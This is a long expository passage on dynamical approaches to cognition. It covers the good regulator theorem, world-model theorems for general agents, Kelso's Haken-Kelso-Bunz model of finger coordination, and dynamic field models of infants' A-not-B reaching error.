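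Van Gelder originally distinguished dynamical systems from digital computers by saying that distances between states matter in dynamical systems but not in digital computers. Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn pointed out that if the distance between two states of a Turing machine is defined as the smallest number of steps from one to the other, the machine's behaviour also depends on distance. Van Gelder doubted that this measure always met the mathematical definition of a distance, but he still amended his distinction to count only distances that somebody can specify without first knowing how the system behaves.

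The theory of computation also limits what self-organisation can explain. Some dynamicists hold that behaviour emerges when brain and body rearrange themselves to satisfy a task's constraints. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij replied that, for certain systems of constraints, no procedure can reliably find the right arrangement in realistic time, whether it is central, modular or self-organised. A task with 60 yes-or-no choices that constrain one another has about 10^18 combinations, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 36 years. Good methods do far better on many such problems, but on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, none is fast on every case.

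This also applies to dynamical systems, even though they have no program. A ball rolling downhill always comes to rest, but often in a shallow valley instead of the deepest one, and a network that settles into an attractor may likewise have reached a wrong answer. If a noisy physical process did reach the right answer quickly every time, and a computer could simulate it efficiently, the simulation would be the fast procedure that the assumption rules out. Van Rooij's point therefore applies to dynamicists as much as to Newell and Simon, who made efficient search central to intelligence. Both sides have to explain which constraints a task really involves and why a brain can satisfy them in time.

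### The good regulator theorem

Ashby, whom dynamicists count among their forerunners, also co-wrote the best-known argument that successful systems need internal models. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates. They concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival.

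In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system's state and a regulator's response together produce an outcome. The regulator succeeds when outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and these lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring the response whose outcome is more common. So a regulator with the lowest possible entropy varies its response to a state only when the responses lead to the same outcome. The simplest such regulator gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

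A heating and cooling unit that heats on cold days, cools on hot days and does nothing on mild ones fits the description well, because its responses correspond to the weather. But if the house is so well insulated that it stays at 20 °C all year unaided, the simplest successful regulator always does nothing, and by the theorem's standard that is a model too. The measure of success is also odd, because a house that is always at −10 °C has zero entropy and so counts as perfectly regulated.

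The 1970 theorem does not prove that brains contain models. Its title overstates the result, since complicated regulators can succeed without meeting its definition of a model. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes, the theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state and deterministic mappings, neither of which holds for an agent with a memory and limited senses. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits the theorem using the modern mathematics of dynamics and information, and treats today's research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics.

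### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) change the definition of "model" and prove a theorem that covers every good regulator. Their agent and environment are deterministic and change in steps. At each step the agent acts according to its internal state, the environment changes and affects the agent's sensors, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

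For example, a thermostat might have two states, ON and OFF. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat switches to OFF when it senses 21 degrees or more and to ON when it senses 19 or less. The good set is 19 to 21 degrees. From ON at 19, the thermostat and room go to ON at 20, OFF at 21, OFF at 20 and back to ON at 19. They never leave these four combinations, which are all in the good set, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

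An observer can now say that in state ON the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and in state OFF at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. Somebody who believed the room was at 19 or 20 and then heated it would expect 20 or 21. A reading of 21 would rule out 20, which fits the belief attached to OFF. A reading of 20 would rule out 21, but the thermostat stays ON, so its belief returns to "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of information as forgetting. They prove that such an interpretation exists for every good regulator in their sense, including one that regulates its own internal condition, though its beliefs are still about its environment.

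The theorem is so general because some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can say it always believes the door is in some acceptable position, whatever it senses. At the other extreme, a detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that depend in detail on the evidence. Many of the simple creatures that dynamicists study lie in between. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always start by building a model.

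The observer decides where the agent ends, what counts as good, and which group of combinations to use. The system's behaviour has to support these choices, but different choices can produce different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues think this makes models acceptable even within a dynamical approach, because the beliefs come from how agent and environment are coupled and do not have to explain that coupling. That seems right, but it gives very little support to a symbolic theorist, because the proof does not require the agent to contain a part that stands for the room.

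### World models in general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. They present it as an answer to Brooks, whose slogan was that the world is its own best model. They assume an environment with at least two actions and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees which state it is in, and each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. A world model is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

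The agent receives a goal and chooses actions according to the goal and its history. Goals can be sequences, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or alternatives, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who can observe which action the agent chooses for each goal can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

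√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.3, the bound works out as follows.

| Depth n | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.068 | 0.205 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.020 |

Even an agent that often fails must therefore have captured a lot about its world if it manages very long tasks. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% is about 0.005, five times that probability.

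The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a stiff door succeeds with probability 0.35. The robot's goal is to try the door 20 times and succeed either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these. A perfect agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards, because the chance of at most 6 successes is 42% and the chance of at most 7 is 60%. The switch at 7 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.35. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in the estimate.

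The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If a goal concerns just the next state, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach it, but not how likely. It chooses the same action whether two actions have chances of 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind behaves in a way that gives no useful bounds on any transition probability. Many of the dynamicists' favourite devices, including Watt's governor, react to present conditions and do not pursue sequences of goals, so the theorem gives no reason to look for a world model in them.

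Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the average error of the recovered model still fell at about the rate the theorem gives as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, so good average performance may be enough for the method to work.

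*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two bets achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choice reveals nothing. Because the goals carry no penalty for slowness, an agent can carry them out perfectly by wandering at random, so only the first choice requires any knowledge. The goals also concern the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

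### Having a model and being describable as having one

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is still loosely defined, and the two recent theorems show that the definition matters. Virgo and colleagues attribute beliefs to a thermostat by describing it in a way that fits its behaviour. Richens and colleagues extract the actual probabilities of an agent's environment, using one procedure that works for every agent that meets the conditions. This procedure would get nothing from the thermostat, because the thermostat has only one task and cannot take bets.

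Richens and colleagues draw a similar contrast with older theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that a sufficiently consistent agent behaves as if it had beliefs and preferences. It may be possible to fit beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, but that does not show the agent has learned anything about the world.

Yet the claim that the agent "contains" a model is also weaker than it sounds, because the theorem concerns only which action the agent chooses for each history and goal. It would apply equally to a program that plans with symbols, a network with continuous activity or an enormous lookup table. Richens and colleagues state that they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In the terms of the debate about the governor, the information is present in the policy, but the theorem does not identify an internal state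 that represents anything.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers agents that bet on the results of their actions, and proves that doing well on average requires an internal state that carries predictive information. An agent that rarely makes the wrong bet must distinguish situations that call for different bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that are not told which task or environment they are in, so anything they know about it must be in their memory of what has happened to them. Both papers come close to Crutchfield's idea of grouping pasts by what they predict. They count against the view that flexible agents can do without internal models, but not against dynamical accounts of cognition, since a continuous quantity can carry a prediction as well as a symbol can.

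All these theorems concern what an agent knows, and they take its goals as given. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the observer supplies the good set. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the experimenter gives the agent a goal as a logical formula. Richens and colleagues compare their method with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its world. Their own method can be used on an agent whose values nobody wrote down only if the agent also accepts instructions. Inverse reinforcement learning is more relevant to such an agent, but it needs the world model first, and it can determine the goal completely only if we know how the agent would behave in several different environments.

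## Experiments on coordinated movement: Kelso's finger studies

Theorems can settle what a continuous system can do, but finding out whether people work like one takes experiments. The experiment dynamicists cite most often needs no equipment. A person holds out both index fingers and wags them from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, then speeds up. At some point the fingers stop moving in parallel and start mirroring each other, both swinging inwards and then both outwards. People who begin with the mirror pattern keep it however fast or slowly they go.

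In the parallel pattern, called alternating or anti-phase, one finger bends while the other straightens. Both fingers bend together in the mirror pattern, which is called in-phase. Scott Kelso reported the switch between these patterns in 1981 and 1984. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, put the usual switching point at about two cycles a second. Nobody tells the participants to change pattern, and a faster beat carries no information about which pattern to adopt.

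Many scientists explained skilled movement by *motor programs*, stored instructions that the brain runs as needed. On that view, the fingers switch patterns because one program replaces another when the speed passes some limit, which Fuchs and Kelso compare to an automatic gearbox changing gear. Kelso proposed instead that the alternating pattern becomes unstable, and the fingers fall into the pattern that is still stable.

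### One variable for two hands

Each finger moves in a repeating cycle, and its phase is its position in that cycle, measured as an angle. The difference between the two phases, the *relative phase* φ, is 0° in mirror movement and 180° in alternation. Many muscle fibres and nerve cells take part in the movement, but φ alone is enough to distinguish the two patterns. Kelso therefore treated it as a *collective variable*, which physicists call an order parameter.

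The idea came from Hermann Haken, a physicist known for a theory of lasers. His more general theory of self-organisation, synergetics, holds that a few collective variables govern a large system's behaviour when it is close to an abrupt change. Physicists can sometimes derive these variables from equations for the system's parts. Kelso, Ding and Schöner (1992), in *Dynamic Pattern Formation*, concede that this can't be done for most living systems, because nobody knows the equations, and that such systems may lack the clear separation between fast and slow processes that Haken's derivation needs. They work from behaviour instead. The experimenter finds a point where behaviour changes abruptly, identifies a quantity that differs between the patterns before and after, and studies how that quantity changes. Other researchers have since looked for collective variables in language models and other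 much less obvious places.

Haken, Kelso and Heinz Bunz published an equation for φ in 1985. If the two fingers are alike, exchanging them turns φ into −φ and should make no other difference. The rate of change must also repeat every 360°. The simplest expression that meets both requirements is −a sin φ, which drives φ towards 0° from almost anywhere and so allows only mirror movement. Another term, −2b sin 2φ, pulls φ towards whichever of 0° and 180° is nearer. Together they make the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model:

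dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both a and b are positive. Now suppose the fingers are alternating and something pushes φ a small angle u away from 180°. In radians, sin φ is then about −u and sin 2φ about 2u, so

du/dt = (a − 4b)u

The disturbance shrinks only if b/a exceeds 1/4. Near mirror movement the same calculation gives du/dt = −(a + 4b)u, so disturbances there always shrink. In the model, b/a falls as the fingers speed up.

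The table sets a = 1. Recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its initial size. The last column gives the distance from 180° to the edge of the basin of attraction, where cos φ = −1/(4b).

| b | Recovery time, alternation | Recovery time, mirror movement | Push that ends alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 76° |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 60° |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.45 | 34° |
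| 0.2 | none; disturbances grow | 0.56 | any |

At b = 0.2 a disturbance grows by a factor of 2.7 every 5 time units, and the fingers end up mirroring each other. If they then slow down, b/a rises above 1/4 and alternation becomes an attractor again, but the fingers keep mirroring each other because that movement is also an attractor. This is called hysteresis, and Kelso's participants showed it too.

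### Watching a pattern lose its stability

The switch is weak evidence for the equation, because Haken and colleagues chose an equation that would produce it. Fuchs and Kelso accept that reproducing what a model's makers put into it is little evidence for the model. *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips* lists the observations that Haken and colleagues set out to reproduce, including the two stable patterns, the sudden switch, and the way movements get smaller as they get faster. Hysteresis was also one of the original findings.

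The better tests concern what happens just before the switch. According to the table, alternating fingers should take longer to recover from a disturbance as they approach the critical speed. Kelso's group disturbed the coordination at different speeds and measured the recovery, and Fuchs and Kelso call the agreement with theory remarkable. The relative phase should also wander more, because random variation in the nervous system keeps pushing it while the restoring pull weakens, and the group found that it does. Zaal, Bingham and Schmidt (2000), from another laboratory, likewise summarise the evidence as showing that departures from alternation become larger, more frequent and longer-lasting near the transition.

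Wandering can also end the pattern early. When b = 0.3, alternation is still stable, but a chance push of 34° is enough to end it. Kelso and colleagues saw such early switches in the original experiments. They explain that if the experimenter raises the tempo extremely slowly, noise has time to carry the fingers into the more stable pattern long before alternation becomes unstable, and the experiment would miss the instability. The tempo therefore has to rise slowly compared with the time the fingers need to recover from a push, but quickly compared with the typical wait for a chance switch.

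We would not expect any of this from a gearbox, because a gear does not loosen before the car shifts out of it. A defender of motor programs could reply that people do most things less accurately when they hurry. That might explain the larger variation, but it explains less well why mirror movement stays steady at the same speed. The results do not rule out every possible program, but they do show that a bare rule such as "above this speed, use the other pattern" leaves out things that experimenters can measure.

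### Switching on purpose

People can also switch patterns deliberately, and a theory of involuntary slips might not explain that. Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988), in *Dynamics Governs Switching Among Patterns of Coordination in Biological Movement*, tested deliberate switching in four people. A metronome set the speed for ten cycles and then stopped. The participant kept going for ten more cycles, until a tone signalled them to switch immediately to the other pattern. Cameras tracked infrared lights on the fingers 200 times a second. The switch counted as complete when φ had stayed within 15° of its new value for two cycles.

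Going from mirror movement to alternation took about twice as long as going the other way, and each of the four participants showed the difference. To model this, Kelso and colleagues added a term for the intention:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ − c sin(φ − ψ)

Here ψ is the relative phase the person intends and c is the strength of the intention. They took a = 1 and b = 0.5 per second from the earlier experiments on involuntary switching. They set c, the only new number, at 10 per second so that the switching times would be roughly the right size. With noise included, the model gave average times of 0.41 seconds for switching to mirror movement and 0.85 seconds for switching to alternation. The overall size of these times matches partly because c was fitted, but the longer time for leaving mirror movement, the more stable pattern, comes from a and b, which were fixed beforehand.

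The extra term also explains how people can alternate at speeds where they would normally slip. If someone intends to alternate, ψ is 180°, and the condition for stability changes from 4b > a to 4b + c > a. With enough effort, people can keep alternating, though this remains the less stable of the two patterns.

The intention enters this model much as a goal enters a symbolic program. The term ψ is a number for the desired pattern, whereas Watt's governor contains no number for the desired speed. The value of ψ is set from outside the equation, by the experimenter's tone and the participant's understanding of the instructions. The model shows how an aim can act on a continuous system without replacing its existing tendencies. It does not explain where the aim comes from, although Kelso later tried to explain how purposes arise in infants.

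Practice can change these tendencies too. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, had people practise a pattern in which one finger trails the other by a quarter of a cycle. Untrained people cannot hold this pattern steadily, but with training it became an attractor. Nobody gave the participants an equation, but the experimenters chose the target pattern and told them about it.

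### Unlike limbs and separate people

An arm and a leg have different natural rhythms, so the symmetry behind the original equation no longer holds. Fuchs and Kelso describe how the model then gains a constant, δ, which is roughly the difference between the two natural frequencies:

dφ/dt = δ − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The attractors shift by unequal amounts. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, mirror movement settles about 4° away from perfect synchrony and alternation about 11° away from 180°. When alternation fails, φ should also tend to leave it in one particular direction, whereas with identical fingers it can go either way. At high speed there may be no attractor left. One limb then keeps gaining on the other, but more slowly each time they come near the old in-phase position. Experiments on people moving unlike limbs agreed with these predictions, which nobody had in mind when choosing the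 original equation.

The two limbs can belong to different people. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey asked pairs of seated people to swing their lower legs in time while watching each other. As the pace rose, alternating pairs slipped into moving together, while pairs who started together stayed together. No nerve connects one person's leg to the other's, so the coupling must have been visual. Coupling can also occur through hearing. A person who bends one finger between the beats of a metronome will start bending it on the beat once the metronome is fast enough. Kelso's laboratory later let people coordinate with an on-screen hand that a computer moved in real time using a version of the Haken-Kelso-Bunz equations.

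These results are the best evidence that the equation describes a relation between rhythmic things and does not depend on one particular circuit. They also give some empirical content to van Gelder's claim that the relevant system can extend beyond the body. A symbolic theorist can still say that each person perceives the other and adjusts, and that the interesting processing happens in each person's head.

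### Muscles or perception

The traditional explanation for why people's hands favour the mirror pattern is that the nervous system tends to activate matching muscles on both sides together. Mechsner, Kerzel and colleagues rejected this explanation in *Perceptual basis of bimanual coordination* (2001). Wagging the fingers symmetrically ordinarily uses matching muscles, but when one palm faces up and the other down, it requires non-matching ones. People with their hands in this position still drifted into the pattern that was symmetrical in space. Mechsner and colleagues found the same bias when people tapped with two fingers of each hand.

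In their most striking task, participants turned two cranks that moved two visible flags. The left flag turned once for each turn of the left hand, but the right flag turned only three-quarters as far as the right hand. According to *The PCT Model of Bimanual Coordination*, participants had to keep the flags circling symmetrically, which required four turns of the right hand for every three of the left. This rhythm is extremely hard to produce deliberately, but people managed it by watching the flags. Mechsner and colleagues concluded that such coordination is "purely perceptual in nature", and that people organise voluntary movement by representing the perceptual goal while the muscle activity adjusts itself.

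A pattern similar to the one in the finger experiments appears when people only watch movement. Wilson (2003) describes experiments in which people judged how steady the relation between two oscillating dots looked. Dots moving together looked steadiest, dots moving in opposite directions looked less steady, and dots a quarter-cycle apart looked inherently irregular. Faster movement made opposite motion look less steady but did not affect how steady motion together looked. In an earlier study of the hand and foot, Carson, Goodman and colleagues (1995) also found that stability depended on the direction of movement, not on which muscles produced it.

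But "purely" goes too far. In 2000 Richard Carson's group had people twist both forearms back and forth while holding handles. When the handles turned about matching axes, people switched from alternating to mirror movement, as usual. When one axis ran above the hand and the other below it, they switched from mirror movement to alternating. Carson's group attributed this to constraints from muscles and skeleton. A review by Shea (2016) still presents the muscular and perceptual findings side by side.

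The perceptual account is compatible with Kelso's equation, since φ can also be the relation between two seen or felt movements. But it makes the experiments hard to use as an argument against representation, because they can show that coordinated movement has attractors without showing that people lack representations. Mechsner and colleagues do without internal models that translate between movement and perception, but they still explain the behaviour by a represented goal.

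### A law or a description

Philosophers disagree about whether the equation explains the switch or merely describes it. In 2008 Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein pointed to models of this kind as evidence that cognitive scientists can explain behaviour without dividing a system into working parts. David Kaplan and Carl Craver replied in 2011 that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces it, and its equations correspond to causal relations among them. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz equation fails this test as it stands, because φ and the speed of movement are features of the behaviour to be explained.

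Defenders of the model say it does more than describe, because one can deduce the pattern of movement from a speed and a starting position, as one could from a natural law. The deduction works even for cases that have not happened, such as a finger knocked off course. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, accepts this but thinks it misses why critics worry that the model only describes. The equation applies to things that behave as coupled oscillators, but it cannot be used to identify those things or predict when it will fail. A description of the nerves and muscles involved probably could. The worry does not apply to dynamical models that describe mechanisms.

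Carson's reversed switch illustrates the problem, because the original equation gave no reason to expect that moving an axle would make mirror movement the unstable pattern. Fuchs and Viktor Jirsa needed that experimental result before they could repair the model, which they did by replacing a with (1 − 2σ)a, where σ runs from 0 for matching axes to 1 for opposite ones. The extended model also predicts that halfway between, at σ = 0.5, the two patterns should be equally stable at every speed. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments with gradually shifted axes support the extended model.

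Haken and colleagues did try to get beneath φ. They modelled each finger as an oscillator that keeps itself going, and added a coupling between the two with strengths α (negative) and β (positive). If r measures the size of the movements, the algebra gives

a = −α − 2βr² and b = βr²/2

Alternation is then stable only while r² exceeds −α/(4β). Since faster movements are smaller, alternation must eventually fail, which would explain why b/a falls with speed. In a 2002 review, Peter Beek, Lieke Peper and Andreas Daffertshofer considered the model's account of relative phase well established but its oscillator equations questionable. In *Traversing Scales*, Jirsa, Kelso and Fuchs also tried to link the behaviour to brain activity.

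Kaplan and Craver's standard is too strict if it implies that the equation explains nothing. The equation accounts for slow recovery, growing variation, the sudden switch and the failure to switch back as consequences of one change in stability, which a list of those four facts would not do. But their criticism is right that the equation does not explain why b/a falls, which is the question that matters most to a physiologist.

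### From fingers to thought

Van Gelder used the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model to show philosophers what a dynamical account of cognition looks like. The strength of this example depends largely on how typical finger-wagging is of cognition. The task suits the method unusually well because it is rhythmic, has one obvious collective variable, and contains a sharp switch that helps an experimenter find that variable. Nobody knows what the corresponding variable would be for planning a journey or doing long division.

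The experiments on hearing "say" or "stay" borrowed this method directly. Riley and Holden explain that the length of the silent gap replaces the metronome, and the two words replace the two patterns of movement. The resulting model also predicted effects that experimenters later confirmed. Recognising a word is closer to thought than wagging a finger is, but the task still involves two alternatives and a variable that the experimenter controls.

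Fuchs and Kelso also argue against motor programs by pointing out that anyone who can write by hand can write legibly with a foot, without practice and with quite different muscles. This counts against a stored list of commands to particular muscles, but it fits well with a more abstract stored plan for the shapes of the letters, which is what a symbolic theorist would propose.

The finger studies give good reason to think that stability and its loss organise rhythmic coordination, and that an abrupt, rule-like change need not come from a rule. They are only weak evidence against Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which concerned general intelligence of roughly human scope. Shakey had control loops running in layers beneath its planner, and a defender of the hypothesis can place finger coordination in a similar layer. In Kelso's experiment on deliberate switching, people first had to understand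 an instruction and remember what the tone meant, and the equation describes only what happened after that.

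## Experiments on infants' reaching and adults' choices

Dynamicists have applied their methods to rhythmic movement and also to behaviour that psychologists usually explain by what a person knows or wants, such as a baby's search for a hidden toy or an adult's choice between two gambles.

### The A-not-B error

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described a mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy under a lid at one place, A, waits a few seconds and lets the baby reach for it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at a second place, B, while the baby watches. Babies of eight to ten months usually reach back to A. Most babies over twelve months reach to B.

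Piaget thought that the younger babies lacked the *object concept*, the belief that things go on existing when nobody is looking at or handling them. But the error depends on details that should not affect such a belief. Smith (2005) points out in *Cognition as a dynamic system* that babies search correctly if they can reach straight away, and that experimenters can produce or remove the error by changing the wait, the look of the lids or the number of earlier reaches to A. In other kinds of test, much younger babies seem to expect hidden objects to persist.

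Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explained the error without an object concept. Their model, a *dynamic field*, describes how a baby settles on a direction in which to reach. Its main equation is, in slightly simplified notation,

τ ∂u/∂t = −u + h + S_task + S_cue + S_memory + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′, t)) dx′

- u(x, t) is the activation at time t of a plan to reach in direction x. The baby reaches wherever a high enough peak forms.
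- τ sets how quickly activation changes. The term −u makes it fade, and h is the resting level to which it returns.
- S_task is the steady input from the two lids, which are always in view.
- S_cue is the brief input from watching the experimenter hide the toy.
- S_memory is the trace that earlier reaches have left. It grows with each reach to A.
- The integral adds up the influence of all the other directions. Only points above a threshold exert any, because f is close to zero below it. The function w makes nearby directions support each other and distant ones suppress each other.

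Without the integral, the competition between A and B is easy to calculate. Suppose the cue raises activation at B to 4 units above rest, which then fades as e^(−t), with t in seconds, while memory keeps A at 1 unit. B stays ahead for about 1.4 seconds, so a baby who can reach at once goes to B. After 3 seconds B has fallen to 0.2, so a baby who has to wait that long goes to A. For B to still be ahead after 3 seconds, its activation would have to start above 20 units.

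The integral can also make a peak outlast the cue, because neighbouring points keep one another active once the peak passes the threshold. Thelen and colleagues modelled development by raising h, which brings the field closer to the threshold. In their model, older babies differ from younger ones in how well a plan sustains itself.

Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues (2009), in *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching*, ran the model 300 times for each combination of cue strength and delay. With no delay, errors became steadily rarer as the cue grew stronger. With a three-second delay, errors stayed common across a wide range of cues, then dropped suddenly for the strongest ones. Real babies also made fewer errors without a delay, and needed a more striking cue to reach correctly after a three-second delay. Almost any theory with a fading memory would predict these results in babies,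 but the model's sudden drop is more distinctive because it comes from the threshold.

### Changing the task and the body

In 1999 Smith, Esther Thelen and their colleagues removed the toy. In each trial, the experimenter waves one of two identical lids and, after a pause, lets the baby reach. The experimenter waves the lid at A six times and then the lid at B. Clearfield and colleagues report that in this version 80% of babies aged eight to ten months typically reach back to A. Nothing is hidden, so the babies can't be making the mistake because they think a hidden object has ceased to exist. A follower of Piaget could still reply that the two tasks may produce the same mistake for different reasons.

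The researchers next had babies of eight and ten months sit for the A trials, then stand to watch the cue at B and reach. According to Smith, the babies reached correctly, while other distractions did not help. The explanation is that a memory of reaching specifies how to move the arm from a particular starting position. When the baby stands up, that memory no longer fits, so it stops biasing the reach towards A.

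Standing up changes several things at once, including the baby's view. *Postural change effects on infants' AB task performance* separated some of them by raising the table together with the baby in one condition. Those babies did poorly, as did babies who stayed seated. Only babies who stood up while the table stayed in place succeeded. Performance depended on where the hiding places were relative to the hand, which suggests that the error arises in planning the reach, not in carrying it out. This supports the field model's account of the memory but narrows the meaning of "bodily", since standing up matters only because it moves the hand's starting point.

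Smith also describes an experiment with wrist weights, which was still in preparation in 2005. Babies who reached with heavy arms on the A trials and light arms on the B trials, or the other way round, did not make the error. They performed like babies two or three months older.

In a later study of arm weights, *Integration of Thought and Action*, Arterberry, Hespos and Herth (2017) tested 35 children aged 24 months in a search task where the toy moves while out of sight, and found that the weights made the search more accurate. A child can wear the weights throughout that task, so the benefit need not come from a mismatch with earlier reaches. Perhaps a heavy arm just slows down a hasty reach, but that would not explain why Smith's babies also improved when their arms became lighter.

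### Memory, inhibition and social signals

In the early 1980s, the developmental psychologist Adele Diamond had attributed the error to two abilities that are still immature in the first year. Working memory keeps the toy's new place in mind, and inhibition holds back the reach that succeeded before. Diamond found in 1985 that the delay needed to produce the error grew from less than 2 seconds at seven and a half months to more than 10 seconds at twelve months.

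In *Looking closely at infants' performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task* (2001), Diamond objected that Thelen's group had not been studying the same task as most laboratories. The group's lids blended into the background and stood 12.5 cm apart, while most laboratories used conspicuous covers about 30 cm apart. Babies got four training trials and six further trials at A, instead of the usual one or two. The experimenters also switched to B on schedule, even if the baby had just reached to the wrong place, so some babies who then reached to A may not have formed the habit they were said to be persisting in.

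Diamond's most damaging evidence was that babies made the error as reliably after one reach to A as after three, and just as reliably when they had never reached to A and had only watched the experimenter retrieve the toy there. If babies are drawn to A by a memory of their own movements, those who only watched should not have been drawn there.

A later experiment partly restores support for the bodily account. In 2006 Matthew Longo and Bennett Bertenthal confirmed that nine-month-olds make the error after only watching an experimenter reach, when the experimenter uses the hand on the same side as the toy but not when the experimenter reaches across the body. Babies of that age rarely reach across their own bodies, so they may code other people's reaches as reaches they could make themselves. The memory trace in the field model would then have to include observed actions as well as performed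 ones, which the equation permits but the original theory did not emphasise.

The two theories partly agree. Diamond observed that the field model also requires the baby to remember the target and overcome the last movement, which amount to working memory and inhibition. Diamond's account has the advantage of evidence from the brain, since monkeys with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex fail the task in the same way and under the same conditions as infants. The field model, in turn, describes how the two abilities interact over time, and it gave researchers a reason to try standing the baby up. Inhibition alone gives no such reason, though one could add that the habit is tied to a particular posture.

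Another rival explanation is that the experimenter's behaviour causes the error. In most versions of the task, the experimenter looks at the baby, smiles and talks while hiding the toy. József Topál and colleagues suggested in 2008 that babies take this as a lesson that the toy belongs at A. When the experimenter hid the toy without these signals, errors among ten-month-olds fell from 81% to 41%. John Spencer, Evelina Dineva and Smith replied with simulations in which the signals draw the baby's attention away from the hiding places, so that the cue at B leaves a weaker trace. The simulations reproduced the results, but they relied on an assumption about attention that was made after the results were known. Topál's explanation also seems incomplete, because the error rate was still 41% without the signals.

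This shows that reaching to the wrong place is poor evidence that babies lack an object concept, though it doesn't settle whether they have one. Smith concluded, more radically, that the sustained motor plan is itself the "belief" that the toy persists. Dineva and Schöner (2017) more modestly describe what happens in the task as a decision between two reaches.

The model's creators also disagree with some other dynamicists about representation. In *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind*, Schöner (2019) proposes that attractors in the activity of groups of nerve cells serve as representations, and that decisions and sequences of thought arise when these attractors become unstable. In the field model, a peak of activity that survives the delay guides the baby to a toy that is out of sight. The model can therefore deal with an absent object, which Watt's governor could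 not, but it does so by adding something very like a representation.

### A baby discovers that it can act

In all these experiments the baby already wants to reach for something. Kelso tried to explain an earlier step, in which babies discover that they can make things happen. Piaget had noticed that his son Laurent, not yet three months old, swung the arm tied to a rattle and kept the other almost still. In 1969 Carolyn and David Rovee tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot. Within a few minutes, babies of about three months were kicking three or four times as often as others whose mobile moved independently of their kicks.

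Psychologists classified this as reinforcement, in which rewarding an action makes it more likely. In *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency* (2016), Kelso argued that it shows the birth of agency, by which he means action towards an end. At first the baby kicks spontaneously, which moves the mobile. The baby sees, hears and feels the result and kicks harder, so the mobile moves more. At some point the baby realises that it is making the mobile move. In Kelso's theory, that realisation is a bifurcation in a system made up of the baby and the mobile.

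The model, which Kelso developed with Armin Fuchs, has one equation for the leg, one for the mobile and one for the coupling between them. The leg is an oscillator that keeps itself going, while the mobile is one that swings when pushed and gradually stops. If F is the force driving the leg and y is the movement of the mobile, the coupling is

dF/dt = a y² − kF

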